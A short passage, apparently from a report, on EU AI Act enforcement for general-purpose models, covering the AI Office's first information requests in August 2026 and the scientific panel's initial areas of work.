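No designation based on reach appears to be public as of late November 2026. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for these models on 2 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026), the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, covering safety, security, transparency and copyright.

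The scientists who can alert the European Commission to systemic risks took up their posts in June. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) lists their initial areas of work as evaluations; cyber risks; harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. Shared outages and concentration are not on the list by name, but the AI Office has invited panel members to propose more topics.
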